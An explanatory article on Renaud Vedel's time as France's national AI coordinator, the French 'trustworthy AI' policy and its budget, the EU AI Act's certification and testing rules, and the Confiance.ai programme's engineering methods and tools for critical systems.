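# Renaud Vedel on trustworthy AI, standards and certification in French policy

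## Who is Renaud Vedel, and what did France mean by "trustworthy AI"?

Renaud Vedel is a senior French civil servant who coordinated France's national strategy for artificial intelligence from March 2020 to July 2022. President Emmanuel Macron launched the strategy, which covers AI research, training and industry, in March 2018. While Vedel held the post, the government made *IA de confiance*, or trustworthy AI, one of its industrial priorities. The government used the term mainly for the technical means of evaluating, auditing and certifying AI systems, so that manufacturers could use them where a failure would be dangerous.

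Ministers and company executives made most of the public statements in those years. Vedel's longest known statement on AI regulation came later, in an essay for *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a special issue from Horizons, the party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe. The 2021 policy is therefore weak evidence of his personal views, even though he steered it.

### From the police to AI

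Vedel came to AI through the Interior Ministry. He studied at Sciences Po in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National School of Administration, which trained much of the French administrative elite, according to *Renaud Vedel*, a biography from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). He co-chaired the steering committee of GPAI, an international body. Since 2012 he has held the rank of prefect, which is that of the state's senior territorial representatives.

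According to the profile *Renaud Vedel* on the OECD's AI site, he was legal adviser to the head of the national police from 2005 to 2007, then spent five years in the management of the Paris police headquarters. He was deputy chief of staff to the interior minister from 2012 to 2014, then advised the prime minister on home affairs, security and intelligence until the end of 2016. In that job he worked on the 2015 Intelligence Act, which regulates surveillance by French intelligence services. The Interior Ministry made him its own AI coordinator in 2018.

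On 9 March 2020 the prime minister appointed him national coordinator for artificial intelligence. The announcement, *Nomination de M. Renaud Vedel comme Coordinateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2020), placed him in the Directorate General for Enterprise, which handles industrial policy within the economy ministry. He left on 13 July 2022 to become chief of staff to Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs, the French AI news site ActuIA reported.

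Ministers did not announce a successor until January 2023, when they named Guillaume Avrin, an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience who had run the AI department of LNE, the national testing laboratory. In a press release, the French government (2023) credited him with laying the methodological groundwork there for evaluating intelligent machines. Replacing an administrator with a testing specialist fits the policy's growing emphasis on evaluation, although in the same release the government put training and recruitment first among the strategy's priorities.

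### What the coordinator could decide

The post carried less authority than its title suggests. The clearest description of it is ActuIA's account of the job advertisement the ministry published when Vedel left. The team consisted of the coordinator, a deputy and some interns. The coordinator drafted the strategy, had to get a governing body's approval for each strategic action, and then oversaw the work, including 25 measures in the second phase. The coordinator made spending proposals jointly with the General Secretariat for Investment, the prime minister's office for large public investment programmes. The coordinator had only an advisory role on regulation, giving opinions on texts such as the draft European AI regulation, and also represented the French strategy abroad.

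Other bodies ran much of the strategy. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit court, counts more than twenty of them in the first phase, whose functions were not always spelled out. The first coordinator had worked in a department under the prime minister. The government moved the post to the economy ministry in March 2020, because industry and the spread of AI through the economy had become the pressing questions. By then Inria, the national computer science institute, coordinated the research part, and the armed forces ministry kept control of defence. Research and defence together took about three quarters of the 1.27 billion euros the state committed in the first phase, so the coordinator did not directly control most of the money.

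As coordinator, Vedel led a steering committee that brought together nine ministries, the investment secretariat, Inria and others, but public funding agencies ran the calls for projects and signed the contracts. In the phase after he left, a coordinator could propose a large programme but could not commit the state to it. According to the Cour des comptes, any investment above 15 million euros needed approval from an executive committee and then from the prime minister, which took several months. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gives the threshold as 10 million.

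### How trust became an industrial priority

The 2018 strategy grew out of a report by a mission led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Its first phase focused mostly on research. In the March 2020 announcement, the prime minister's office listed the strategy's aims as attracting talent and investment, spreading AI through the economy, and consolidating an ethical model that balanced innovation with fundamental rights. The list does not include the word "trust", and the closest aim is the one about ethics and rights.

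A more industrial idea of trustworthy AI was developing at the same time. In July 2019 eight large French companies signed a manifesto for AI in the service of industry, committing to make AI a source of growth and jobs in their sectors. ActuIA names Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo among the signatories, and Airbus belonged to the group by 2021. These companies build or supply aircraft, engines, cars and industrial plant. Many of their products are critical systems, meaning systems, such as flight control or train braking, whose failure can kill, injure or cause grave damage. A machine-learning system that works most of the time in a demonstration is of little practical use to such a company unless someone can show a safety authority how it will behave in the remaining cases.

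To address this problem, the state financed a *Grand Défi* (grand challenge) on securing, certifying and improving the reliability of AI-based systems. In 2021 its technology part became the research programme Confiance.ai, which all six of those companies joined. At the launch, Cédric O, then secretary of state for digital affairs, described trusted AI simply as AI for critical systems.

The government announced the second phase of the national strategy on 8 November 2021. The press kit, the French Ministry of the Economy's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), set the goal of making France a leader in embedded and trustworthy AI. Embedded AI runs inside a device, such as a car or a machine tool, instead of in a distant data centre. The kit lists sixteen companies behind the manifesto, including EDF, Michelin, Orange and TotalEnergies (listed as "Total").

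The kit's editorial contains the definition that French policy has used since. It defines trustworthy AI as the set of technologies that will make it possible to evaluate, audit and certify algorithms, so that they are no longer "boîtes noires" (black boxes). The ministers Bruno Le Maire (economy), Frédérique Vidal (research) and Cédric O signed the editorial. Vedel did not sign it, but he is named on the last page of text as the official who steers the strategy.

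The definition covers only tools for checking AI, and an algorithm could be tested with all of them and still fail. Elsewhere in the same kit, the ministry said a system's results should be correct, reliable, robust, secure against attack, interpretable, fair, ethical and respectful of sensitive data. Cédric O's phrase about critical systems refers instead to a class of uses. A recruitment program that unfairly rejects women would not meet the ministry's list of qualities, yet it would hardly count as a critical system in the sense that flight control does. French documents shift between these meanings, and the difference matters for judging results because a country can become good at building test tools without its AI products becoming any fairer.

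The ministry gave two reasons for spending money here. The first was the AI regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Manufacturers would need technical means of meeting its requirements, and the ministry expected the law to have at least as much impact as the GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation. The second was the market. The kit cited an interim report by the consultancy EY, which put private investment in AI projects in nine industrial and financial sectors at 80 billion euros in 2021, including 52 billion for applications that required trust. The 52 billion covers AI investment that depends on trust in some way, which is far more than anyone would pay for a French evaluation tool.

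### The money

The press kit contains a table of planned spending for the second phase, in millions of euros:

| Programme | Public | Private | European | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and talent | 776 | 5 | – | 781 |
| Embedded and decentralised AI | 265 | 310 | 60 | 635 |
| Spreading responsible AI in the economy | 259 | 86 | 16 | 361 |
| Trustworthy AI | 111 | 105 | 10 | 226 |
| Priority research | 134 | – | – | 134 |
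| Total | 1,545 | 506 | 86 | 2,137 |

Trustworthy AI accounts for a little under 11 per cent of the total. Embedded AI was to receive nearly three times as much, and the ministry expected companies to put in more than the state did. The two budget lines partly overlap. An AI system inside a train or a car is often critical, and some of the trustworthy AI money was for platforms on which companies could install AI software on electronic components and test the result. The trustworthy AI money was also meant to pay for trials of Confiance.ai's tools in real conditions and for an industrial partnership with Germany.

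The kit's figures do not quite match. Its text puts the public share for trustworthy AI at 80 million euros, while its table puts it at 111 million. The text also puts the whole plan at 2.22 billion euros. The kit does not explain the gaps.

Plans of this kind also shrank in practice. In the first phase, the state planned 390 million euros for the budget line that contained the *Grands Défis* but committed only about 114 million, according to the Cour des comptes, which calls its estimates approximate because the state tracked the money poorly. For 2023 to 2025, the state budgeted 1.1 billion euros, a third less than it had first announced, and had used only 35 per cent of that by the end of June 2025. The auditors blame pressure on public finances, slow starts, and the need to shift money to generative AI after ChatGPT, which the planners of 2021 had not foreseen. Vedel oversaw the second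 phase's design and announcement but left before most of it began.

### Law, standard, assessment, certificate

The French definition relies on the word "certify", and people debating AI often confuse certification with regulation and standards. The example of a bicycle helmet shows how the three differ.

First, a binding law, the European regulation on personal protective equipment, requires anyone who sells a helmet in the European Union to make sure that it protects the wearer. The requirement is general and does not specify how thick the foam should be.

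The detail comes from a standard, a voluntary technical document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out requirements, methods or vocabulary. The European standard for cycle helmets, EN 1078, specifies how to drop a helmet with a dummy head inside it onto an anvil, and how sharply the head may decelerate. A maker may ignore the standard and prove the helmet's safety some other way. Few do, because following EN 1078 gives a maker a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. It has this effect because it is a harmonised standard, which means that the Commission requested it and cited it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

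Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking that the product meets the requirements. For a helmet, an independent body examines the design and tests samples, and the maker then monitors its own production. For sunglasses, which fall under the same law but carry less risk, the maker does the whole assessment alone.

A certificate is the written attestation that the independent body issues at the end. Certification in this sense always involves a third party, so the sunglasses have no certificate even though they have gone through a conformity assessment. The CE mark on both products is the maker's own declaration. The helmet's certificate covers only the requirements that the body checked, and a test of impact protection doesn't show whether the helmet is comfortable.

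Helmets are easy to certify because engineers agree on what to measure. An AI system may behave well on its test data and badly on a foggy road, and there is no equivalent of a helmet impact test for whether it is "interpretable" or "fair".

The European Union applied the same system to AI in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which legislators adopted two years after Vedel left his post. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment of people. High-risk systems are allowed but carry the heaviest duties. They include AI used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and many safety components of regulated products. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and carry out a conformity assessment. For most of the high-risk uses that the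 Act lists by purpose, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself, as the maker of sunglasses does, without an outside inspector. A third group of systems carries transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for instance, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses, such as spam filters, face few or no specific obligations under the Act, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

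## What has Vedel himself said about reliability, regulation and competitiveness?

In his 2025 essay, Vedel supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses but asks for them to be applied gradually. He also wants companies to have easier access to data and more time for trials. He does not repeat the 2021 strategy's argument about the size of the market. His earlier statements are short and mostly concern other matters.

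### Statements from 2020 to 2024

On 29 June 2020, less than four months into the job, Vedel spoke with his deputy, Nicolas Amar, at the French Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, held online. According to ActuIA (2020), they reviewed the first phase of the national strategy and wanted to extend it to education and the ecological transition, and to involve local authorities and professionals from more sectors. Much of the talk was about training. They expected France to need 7,500 more data scientists within four years, and they wanted more specialists with a bachelor's-level qualification.

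ActuIA's report contains nothing on certification, testing or regulation. It also attributes its quotations to both men together or to neither by name, so readers cannot tell which words were Vedel's. The two men came closest to discussing trust when they reassured teachers that no one planned to take them "out of the game", but that concerns whether people will accept AI rather than whether it works reliably.

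The two men said that education was much less advanced in AI than health, where France was lucky to have a very rich base of medical and administrative data. Vedel returned to the subject of data in the 2025 essay, where access to it was one of his main concerns about European law.

A newsletter from the national AI research programme, PNRIA (2020), reported that the government should formally announce the next steps by the end of that year. It announced this second phase only in November 2021. The surviving press report of the 2020 talk gives no sign that Vedel was already promoting trustworthy AI, but a report of one speech is weak evidence either way.

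The testing laboratory LNE was due to hold its first forum on AI evaluation in Paris on 24 November 2021, two weeks after the second phase began. *Forum de l'évaluation de l'intelligence artificielle*, a notice in the trade publication Contrôles Essais Mesures (2021), listed Vedel among the guests, alongside Cédric Villani and Thomas Courbe, the head of the Directorate General for Enterprise. The notice also says that the strategy Vedel coordinated stressed the need for new methods of measurement and validation, but this is the notice writer's wording, not Vedel's. ActuIA announced round tables on evaluation platforms and regulation, also without quoting him. The two notices show that the organisers billed him to appear, but they do not report his opinions.

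Vedel's first known statement on risk dates from 2024. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an assembly that advises the French government and parliament on behalf of civil society, heard from him for its work on AI and the general interest. The Council's page, CESE (2024), *Il faut prendre en compte les caractéristiques des nouvelles technologies*, quotes one sentence from him, in which he says that when a new technology such as AI enters products and services, it is important to take its characteristics into account to limit the risks.

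Vedel's sentence is close to the reasoning of product-safety law. A train's braking system is still a braking system when it includes a camera and a machine-learning model, but its testers have new things to check, such as how the model behaves in fog. The sentence is too general to show whether he wanted binding rules, voluntary standards or simply better engineering.

### The 2025 essay

Vedel's essay appeared in the special issue from Horizons, the party led by Édouard Philippe, under a title that describes mastery of AI as a condition of French and European strategic autonomy. He mentions that ChatGPT was thirty months old, so he wrote the essay in about May 2025. Philippe had appointed Vedel in 2020, when he was prime minister. In the issue's editorial, Philippe says "excessive" regulation has obstructed breakthrough innovations and left Europe behind the United States and China. Vedel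 also worries about falling behind, but he has a more mixed view of regulation.

Vedel begins by arguing that countries that master AI, or can charge others for access to it, will gain a strategic advantage, and that Europe trails in investment, computing infrastructure, cloud services and the pace of adoption. Regulation is only one of the causes he discusses. He also complains that neither France nor Germany teaches computer science as a core school subject, as Britain has since 2014, and that growing companies find almost no European investors once they need more than 100 million euros.

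Vedel begins by approving of parts of the AI Act, calling measures such as marking AI-generated content and telling people when they are dealing with a machine uncontroversial. He also supports regulating uses that pose a high risk to reliability and safety, or a high risk of discrimination, which he describes as inherent in any statistical system. He therefore thinks controls should extend beyond critical systems to such things as unfair recruitment software.

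Vedel adds that such rules entail supervision throughout a system's life cycle, from data collection to operational use. A single inspection before sale would miss problems that arise later. For example, a hospital may train a model to predict which patients will need intensive care, test it successfully, and then change its admission policy or buy new monitors. The model's inputs then no longer mean quite what they meant in training, so its predictions can get worse even though nobody has changed the software.

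His reservation is about timing. He writes that the methods for putting this demanding framework into practice are "encore en gestation" (still taking shape) and that applying it well will take years. Legislators also went straight to binding law without first trying voluntary rules. He concludes that authorities must be pragmatic and gradual to avoid a harmful regulatory shock.

If nobody yet has good methods for showing that a high-risk system is reliable, that is equally a reason to give companies more time to comply and to be slow in using such systems on patients, job applicants or passengers. Vedel draws only the first conclusion, and he doesn't say who should bear the risk while the methods mature. The longer supervised trials he also asks for would be a partial answer.

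Vedel wrote that AI systems could not plan subtle sequences of actions and often made gross errors, a technical claim that is out of date as of 2026. AI agents still make mistakes, but they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires planning.

### Data as a condition of reliability

The most original part of the essay concerns data. Vedel writes that an AI system can be reliable and fair only if enough data is available "dans toutes les configurations d'usage et pour tous les publics" (in every configuration of use and for every group of people). He also sees data as an economic asset that needs to circulate.

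The first half of this is technically sound. A model trained on scans from a large Paris hospital may fail on images from an older machine in a rural clinic. Its developers need scans from that clinic to discover the failure, and probably many more to correct it. If data protection law makes those scans very hard to obtain, it protects patients' privacy but makes their diagnoses somewhat less accurate, so it affects safety as well as growth.

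Vedel thinks the existing law is outdated. He says it grew out of the databases of the 1970s, whereas AI processes data in several stages, including training, later specialisation, bias reduction and everyday use. He calls the regulator's first opinion on the matter, published only in December 2024, very late and piecemeal. He wants regulators to move faster and actively support innovation while respecting rights. Otherwise, he argues, Europe will not develop its own AI for health and education fast enough to keep up with world competition.

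The legal position was somewhat better than he suggests. The December 2024 opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, but the French regulator, the CNIL, had already issued recommendations for AI developers that spring. Article 10 of the AI Act also allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Looser rules would not automatically fill the gaps in the data, because a company could collect more records from the same well-documented patients and learn nothing about the others.

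Vedel ties reliability to competitiveness most directly when he discusses data. He thinks one reform would serve both, because developers need the same records to make a medical system accurate and to bring it to market before foreign rivals. He also says that short trials produce biased systems and hold back innovative companies.

In discussing Europe's strengths, Vedel recommends world-class specialisation in particular sectors and gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. He does not say that reliable AI sells better, or that a certificate would help a French manufacturer win a contract abroad. That argument comes from government documents such as the 2021 strategy. His essay does not mention certification or technical standards, or use the phrase *IA de confiance*. He uses the word *confiance* for relations between copyright holders and AI developers, whose conflicts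 he wants to settle by experimenting for a few years.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests

Vedel's sharpest complaint about the AI Act is that it restricts trials too tightly. He says legislators cut the time limit for regulatory sandboxes and tests in real market conditions from two years in the initial version to six months. He calls the result a factory for creating biases, because biological, climatic and business phenomena all follow annual cycles. He thinks developers need data from at least two full cycles.

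The complaint covers two schemes. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under the supervision of a public authority, which explains what the law requires before the product goes on sale. In a real-world test outside a sandbox, the company is more on its own. It must submit a plan to the authority that monitors the market, and it generally needs participants' informed consent.

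The Act as adopted in 2024 sets no six-month limit on sandboxes. Under Article 58, the period should suit the complexity and scale of the project, and the authority can extend it. The six-month limit is in Article 60, which covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems outside sandboxes. A company can extend such a test by another six months, to a maximum of a year, if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs the time.

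The two-year starting point is harder to find. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 said sandboxes would run for a "limited" time but gave no number, and it had no separate scheme for real-world tests outside them. The Council, which represents the member states, added that scheme, and its negotiating position of late 2022 allowed tests of up to twelve months. Vedel doesn't name the draft he has in mind, and one of the many versions that negotiators circulated may have contained a two-year period.

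| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Council position, 2022 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Limited time, no figure | Period suited to the project, extendable | Period suited to the project, extendable |
| Real-world tests outside sandboxes | No separate scheme | Up to 12 months | 6 months, extendable by 6 |

Vedel is right that negotiators shortened the basic period for one kind of test, but he is wrong about sandboxes. A weaker version of his statistical point still holds. If a system that forecasts demand for hospital beds were tested only from April to September, the test would miss the winter flu season. A one-year test would cover only one winter, which might be unusually mild, so two winters would be better.

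But Vedel overstates the case when he applies this to all phenomena. For software that sorts job applications, the number and variety of applicants probably matter more than the season. Developers can often use records from earlier years too, and providers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after sale. A fixed limit is a crude rule for such different products. For sandboxes, the Act makes the period depend on the project, which is close to what he seems to want.

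### Did Europe choose binding law alone?

To support his call for gradual application, Vedel writes that none of Europe's partners had chosen such a "hard law" approach, and that even California's Democratic governor had given it up. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, in September 2024.

The claim was already too strong when he made it. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires risk management and human oversight, among other duties, for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Its structure resembles that of the EU's AI Act, but its penalties are far lighter. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, compared with 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies that break the EU's rules on high-risk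 systems. The South Korean government also promised at least a year without fines.

California changed course in September 2025, a few months after the essay, when Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. It covers only a handful of companies and the most severe dangers, and has no equivalent of the European duties for recruitment tools or credit-scoring systems.

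Vedel's claim would have been easier to defend if he had written that no major partner had adopted rules as broad as the EU's, with penalties as heavy. That would still justify some caution, since European companies may have to pay for checks that their rivals can skip. His other reason for going slowly, that the methods are immature, is stronger and does not depend on what foreign governments do. European legislators have since delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

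### Does regulation slow innovation?

Vedel thinks European regulation sometimes harms competitiveness. He writes that Europe "locks" things too quickly and too hard in markets where the first company to arrive gains a large advantage and each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. Heavy rules burden small companies more than large ones. He says the end of the negotiations on the AI Act was rushed. In his account, legislators concentrated on large models and missed the recent development of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. He expects the Act to need simplifying.

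Marc Faddoul argues the opposite a few pages earlier in the same issue. He is an AI engineer and researcher who directs AI Forensics, a French non-governmental organisation that audits online platforms and their algorithms. He calls the idea that regulation holds back European innovation a libertarian story spread by technology lobbies, and argues that the European technology industry has suffered more from a lack of rules. His example is Mappy, a French route-planning service that dates back to the Minitel, France's precursor of the web. He says Google Maps displaced Mappy because no rules protected fair competition on search engines.

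Faddoul also sees regulation as a source of power. Europe's market is so large that companies often adopt its rules worldwide, as happened with the GDPR and the USB-C charging port. He thinks the fines under Europe's platform laws, which can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, would deter even the largest companies. For that to work, governments must show they are willing to enforce the rules and must build the capacity to audit algorithms.

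His evidence is only suggestive. Google had far more capital than Mappy and could offer its maps free on millions of phones, so fair search results might not have saved the French company. Faddoul also notes that Y Combinator, the Californian start-up investor, defends the Digital Markets Act, a European law that restrains dominant platforms. Y Combinator owns stakes in companies that compete with those platforms, so it has an obvious interest in the law.

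Vedel and Faddoul disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are mostly discussing different laws. Faddoul defends rules that apply mainly to very large platforms and spare young companies. Vedel praises European competition law for finally reflecting how such platforms work. He objects to obligations on small companies with new products. The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so a ten-person start-up that makes recruitment software faces broadly the same duties as a multinational. The Act eases this burden by giving small firms simplified paperwork and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, but Faddoul's examples don't show that this is enough.

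Vedel's case has its own weakness, which is the order of events. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and by the spring of 2025 only its bans and a duty to train staff applied. Europe's lag in investment and computing power was already large by then, so the Act's high-risk rules cannot have caused it. Older laws such as the GDPR may have contributed, and some investors may have held back in anticipation of the AI Act. But Vedel doesn't estimate either effect, and the shortages of capital and skills he describes would have slowed European companies anyway.

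In *AI is law*, a May 2025 report on the law as an asset for European AI, Bernard (2025) asks regulators and courts to be uncompromising when a company has deliberately broken the rules, and to make clear to innovators how the rules will be applied. This approach makes Faddoul's demand for firmness compatible with Vedel's demand for agility, because a start-up can plan for a strict rule if it knows what evidence the authority will accept. For AI, that depends largely on the methods that Vedel considered unfinished.

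## What did Confiance.ai build, and did French industry gain from it?

Confiance.ai produced an engineering method for AI in critical systems, a public catalogue of guides and software, and at least one tool that a company has put into production. No known figures show that it won French companies market share or exports. It began largely outside Vedel's work, since the state chose the challenge behind it in 2018 and another official ran it.

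### Why testing alone cannot prove a critical system safe

Engineers who write software for trains and aircraft derive each part of the program from written requirements and test each part against its requirement. François Terrier, a programme director at CEA-List, the digital systems institute of France's atomic energy commission, explains in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) why this method doesn't work for machine learning. An engineer can justify any value in a conventional program, he writes, by pointing to the requirement that produced it. This is generally impossible in a neural network, because training sets the values and nobody has fully written down what the network should do.

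Nobody can define a pedestrian as a rule about pixels, for instance, so developers supply thousands of labelled photographs, but these leave gaps. A network trained on photographs of pedestrians in daylight may miss one carrying an umbrella in the snow. Testers can't try every possible image, and Terrier adds that they struggle even to define how much of the possible range a set of tests has covered.

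Rare failures add a statistical problem. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, with 95 per cent confidence, set that chance at 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, engineers can say the failure rate is probably below one per 1,000 hours. Under European guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft. A single failure in n hours would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Strictly speaking, retraining the network would restart the count, because it produces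 a different system.

Engineers avoid this problem by not relying on any single component. If two independent channels each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating the 32,000-hour rate takes about 95,000 failure-free hours per channel, which 100 test units could accumulate in 40 days. But this calculation only holds if the channels fail independently, and two networks trained on the same photographs may both miss the same pedestrian in fog.

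Mathematical proof is another option. Terrier describes how researchers proved that a learned model, part of a system that monitors offshore drilling platforms for broken anchor lines, met its specification within a defined operating range. They could do this because the specification was written in mathematical form. For a camera system, engineers can usually prove something narrower, such as that a slight change in brightness won't alter the output. Large networks are also difficult for the proof software to handle.

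### The Grand Défi and Vedel's part in it

The Innovation Council, a government body that steers innovation funding, chose two AI challenges at its first meeting in July 2018, according to the Cour des comptes. One was about medical diagnosis, and the other, about making AI systems secure and certifiable, became the *Grand Défi* behind Confiance.ai.

Julien Chiaroni directed Confiance.ai from the General Secretariat for Investment. In *Building trust*, Chiaroni (2021) argued that industry had to design safe systems, assess them, and have rules and standards for eventually certifying them. He asked how many tests would be enough but did not claim to know. He proposed collecting evidence throughout the design process so that certification would need fewer tests at the end. He also wanted assessors to examine the whole system, including its data and electronics, because an algorithm that performs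 well on a laboratory computer may respond too slowly on a car's chip.

The state organised the challenge in three pillars. Confiance.ai took on technology, AFNOR coordinated the work on standards, and the evaluation pillar included Prissma, a project on the safety and security of autonomous vehicles.

Experience elsewhere in the national strategy supported Chiaroni's diagnosis. In the state's "AI Challenges", companies and public bodies set problems for AI developers to solve. The sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten, which the Cour des comptes links to the lack of any rigorous evaluation of whether it was robust enough for the job. The auditors also found that the *Grand Défi* lost momentum when its coordinators left, and that the state then kept incomplete records of its funding and results.

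Vedel became national coordinator twenty months after the Council chose the challenge. Confiance.ai started in January 2021, during his term, and its members presented six use cases in Toulouse that October, according to ActuIA's *The Confiance.ai program reveals its first significant results* (2021). The second phase of the strategy, which Vedel steered, included money to extend the challenge. No known document shows that he designed Confiance.ai, chose its partners or shaped its methods, and he left more than two years before it ended.

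### The programme and its method

Nine companies and four research organisations founded Confiance.ai. The companies were Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The research organisations were CEA, Inria and two technological research institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse and IRT SystemX in Saclay, south of Paris. SystemX led the programme. The French Ministry of the Economy put its initial budget at 45 million euros over four years, including 15 million of private money. About fifty partners eventually took part, including start-ups and the testing laboratory LNE.

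The partners spent the first year surveying existing research and tools, according to the programme's closing white paper, Morvan's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024). They then studied industrial cases, built software and wrote guidelines, which they combined into an "end-to-end" method that runs from the first specification to monitoring in service.

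An early step is to describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a camera on a train, this might include speeds up to 160 km/h, rain and darkness, but not heavy snow. The description partly replaces the missing specification. Developers use it to decide what data to collect, testers use it to decide which conditions to cover, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the train is operating outside them.

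The programme used assurance cases, a method that several industries already apply, to link the requirements to the evidence. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* describes how the method breaks a property that is hard to demonstrate into smaller ones that are easier. To show that a train will detect an obstacle in time to brake, for example, engineers could show that the training images cover all the permitted weather, that blur doesn't change the detections, and that the onboard processor responds quickly enough. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence, and a safety authority can challenge any of them separately. The institute built the method into Capella, a systems design tool, so that designers and testers work from the same model. A well-organised assurance case can still omit a hazard that nobody thought of.

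### The tools

*Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (Mangeant, 2025) and IRT SystemX describe several of the programme's tools. Fabien Mangeant is Air Liquide's chief data and AI officer and a former president of the programme.

| Concern | Tool | What engineers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | DQM | Measuring how well a dataset represents the conditions of use |
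| Bias | DebiAI | Exploring data and finding the contexts in which a model does worse |
| Sensor anomalies | TADkit | Comparing and combining about a dozen detection methods |
| Robustness | MOODD | Degrading images and measuring how far performance falls |
| Explainability | Kaa | Finding the features that most influence a prediction |
| Uncertainty | Puncc | Attaching error margins to a model's predictions |

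Puncc uses a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose a model estimates how many hours a pump will run before it needs repair. Engineers compare its estimates with the actual figures for 999 pumps it did not learn from. If the 900th smallest error is 40 hours, they add a margin of plus or minus 40 hours to every new estimate, and at least 90 per cent of the resulting ranges should contain the right answer. The guarantee holds for any model as long as the new pumps resemble the old ones, so it may fail if the company starts installing pumps in a desert.

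Another tool, AIMOS, helps when nobody knows the right answer. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes a test on 45 neural networks that Airbus supplied for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. If a network recommends a certain turn when another aircraft approaches from the left, it should recommend the opposite turn for the mirror-image approach from the right. Testers can check this without knowing which turn is best. Of the 45 networks, 42 were more than 95 per cent stable and the other three were 60 to 70 per cent stable.

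The test was useful because it identified three networks that an engineer should probably reject. It could not show that the other 42 were safe, because a network that always steered towards the other aircraft would also be perfectly symmetrical.

### Counting gas cylinders at night

The best-documented industrial result comes from Air Liquide, which sells industrial gases and uses cameras to count the cylinders it stores outdoors. The company needed accurate counts at any hour and in any weather, but its counting model, trained mostly on sunny daytime images, made noticeably more mistakes at night and in the rain.

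Images of cylinders in snow and darkness were scarce, so SystemX could not simply retrain the model on thousands of them. Instead, it set out to recognise unfamiliar conditions as they occurred, measure how much they affected the count, and keep the system working while gathering new images for later training.

The team instead built NeuralDE, an open-source library that removes raindrops and snowflakes from images and makes night scenes look like day before the counting model receives them. Air Liquide could therefore keep its existing model without retraining it, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). The library halved the night-time counting error and brought precision above 98 per cent. Martin Gonzalez, who led the project, says Air Liquide has deployed it in its production chain.

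If both figures describe the same measure, the night-time error fell from at most about 4 per cent to at most about 2, a useful gain for a stock count. Neither account gives the number of images, nights or sites in the test, and both come from the institute that built the software. How often the cleaning step itself causes mistakes also matters, because software that redraws an image could erase a cylinder or add one that isn't there.

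If a count is wrong, Air Liquide loses money or a delivery is late, so we can learn little from the case about systems whose failure can kill. An obstacle detector with a 2 per cent error rate would be acceptable only if other parts of the vehicle reliably caught its mistakes.

Renault's work on welds is more closely related to safety. Its quality managers had been reluctant to trust AI with critical welds. The programme's partners assessed a weld-inspection system for robustness, explainability and monitoring. CEA-List used AIMOS to rank several models that inspect photographs of rear-axle welds by how reliable their answers remained as the images became blurred or badly exposed. Renault planned to integrate the software into its quality control.

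Renault had not handed all of this work to AI by 2025. The organisers of the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a competition that year on inspecting car-body welds, wrote that a human operator still consistently did the job, partly for legal reasons. Renault may have used the tools on other welds, but better software had not been enough to automate the inspection of these.

### After September 2024

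The programme ended in September 2024. Mangeant counts 13 industrial use cases, more than 50 software components, more than 130 guides and methods, and 85 scientific publications. The French government's *France 2030 : découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (2025) reports more than 180 recommendations and tools, which matches Mangeant's components and guides combined. The Cour des comptes counts more than a hundred software components, so it probably used a different definition.

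The auditors add that the components vary in maturity. For example, one of SystemX's own specialists puts TADkit, the toolbox for sensor data, at level 3 (an experimental proof of concept) on the usual technology readiness scale, which runs to level 9 (a system proven in operation). The specialist presents this as a strength, and it is a respectable result for a research programme. A manufacturer would still have years of work to do before relying on such a tool in a certified product.

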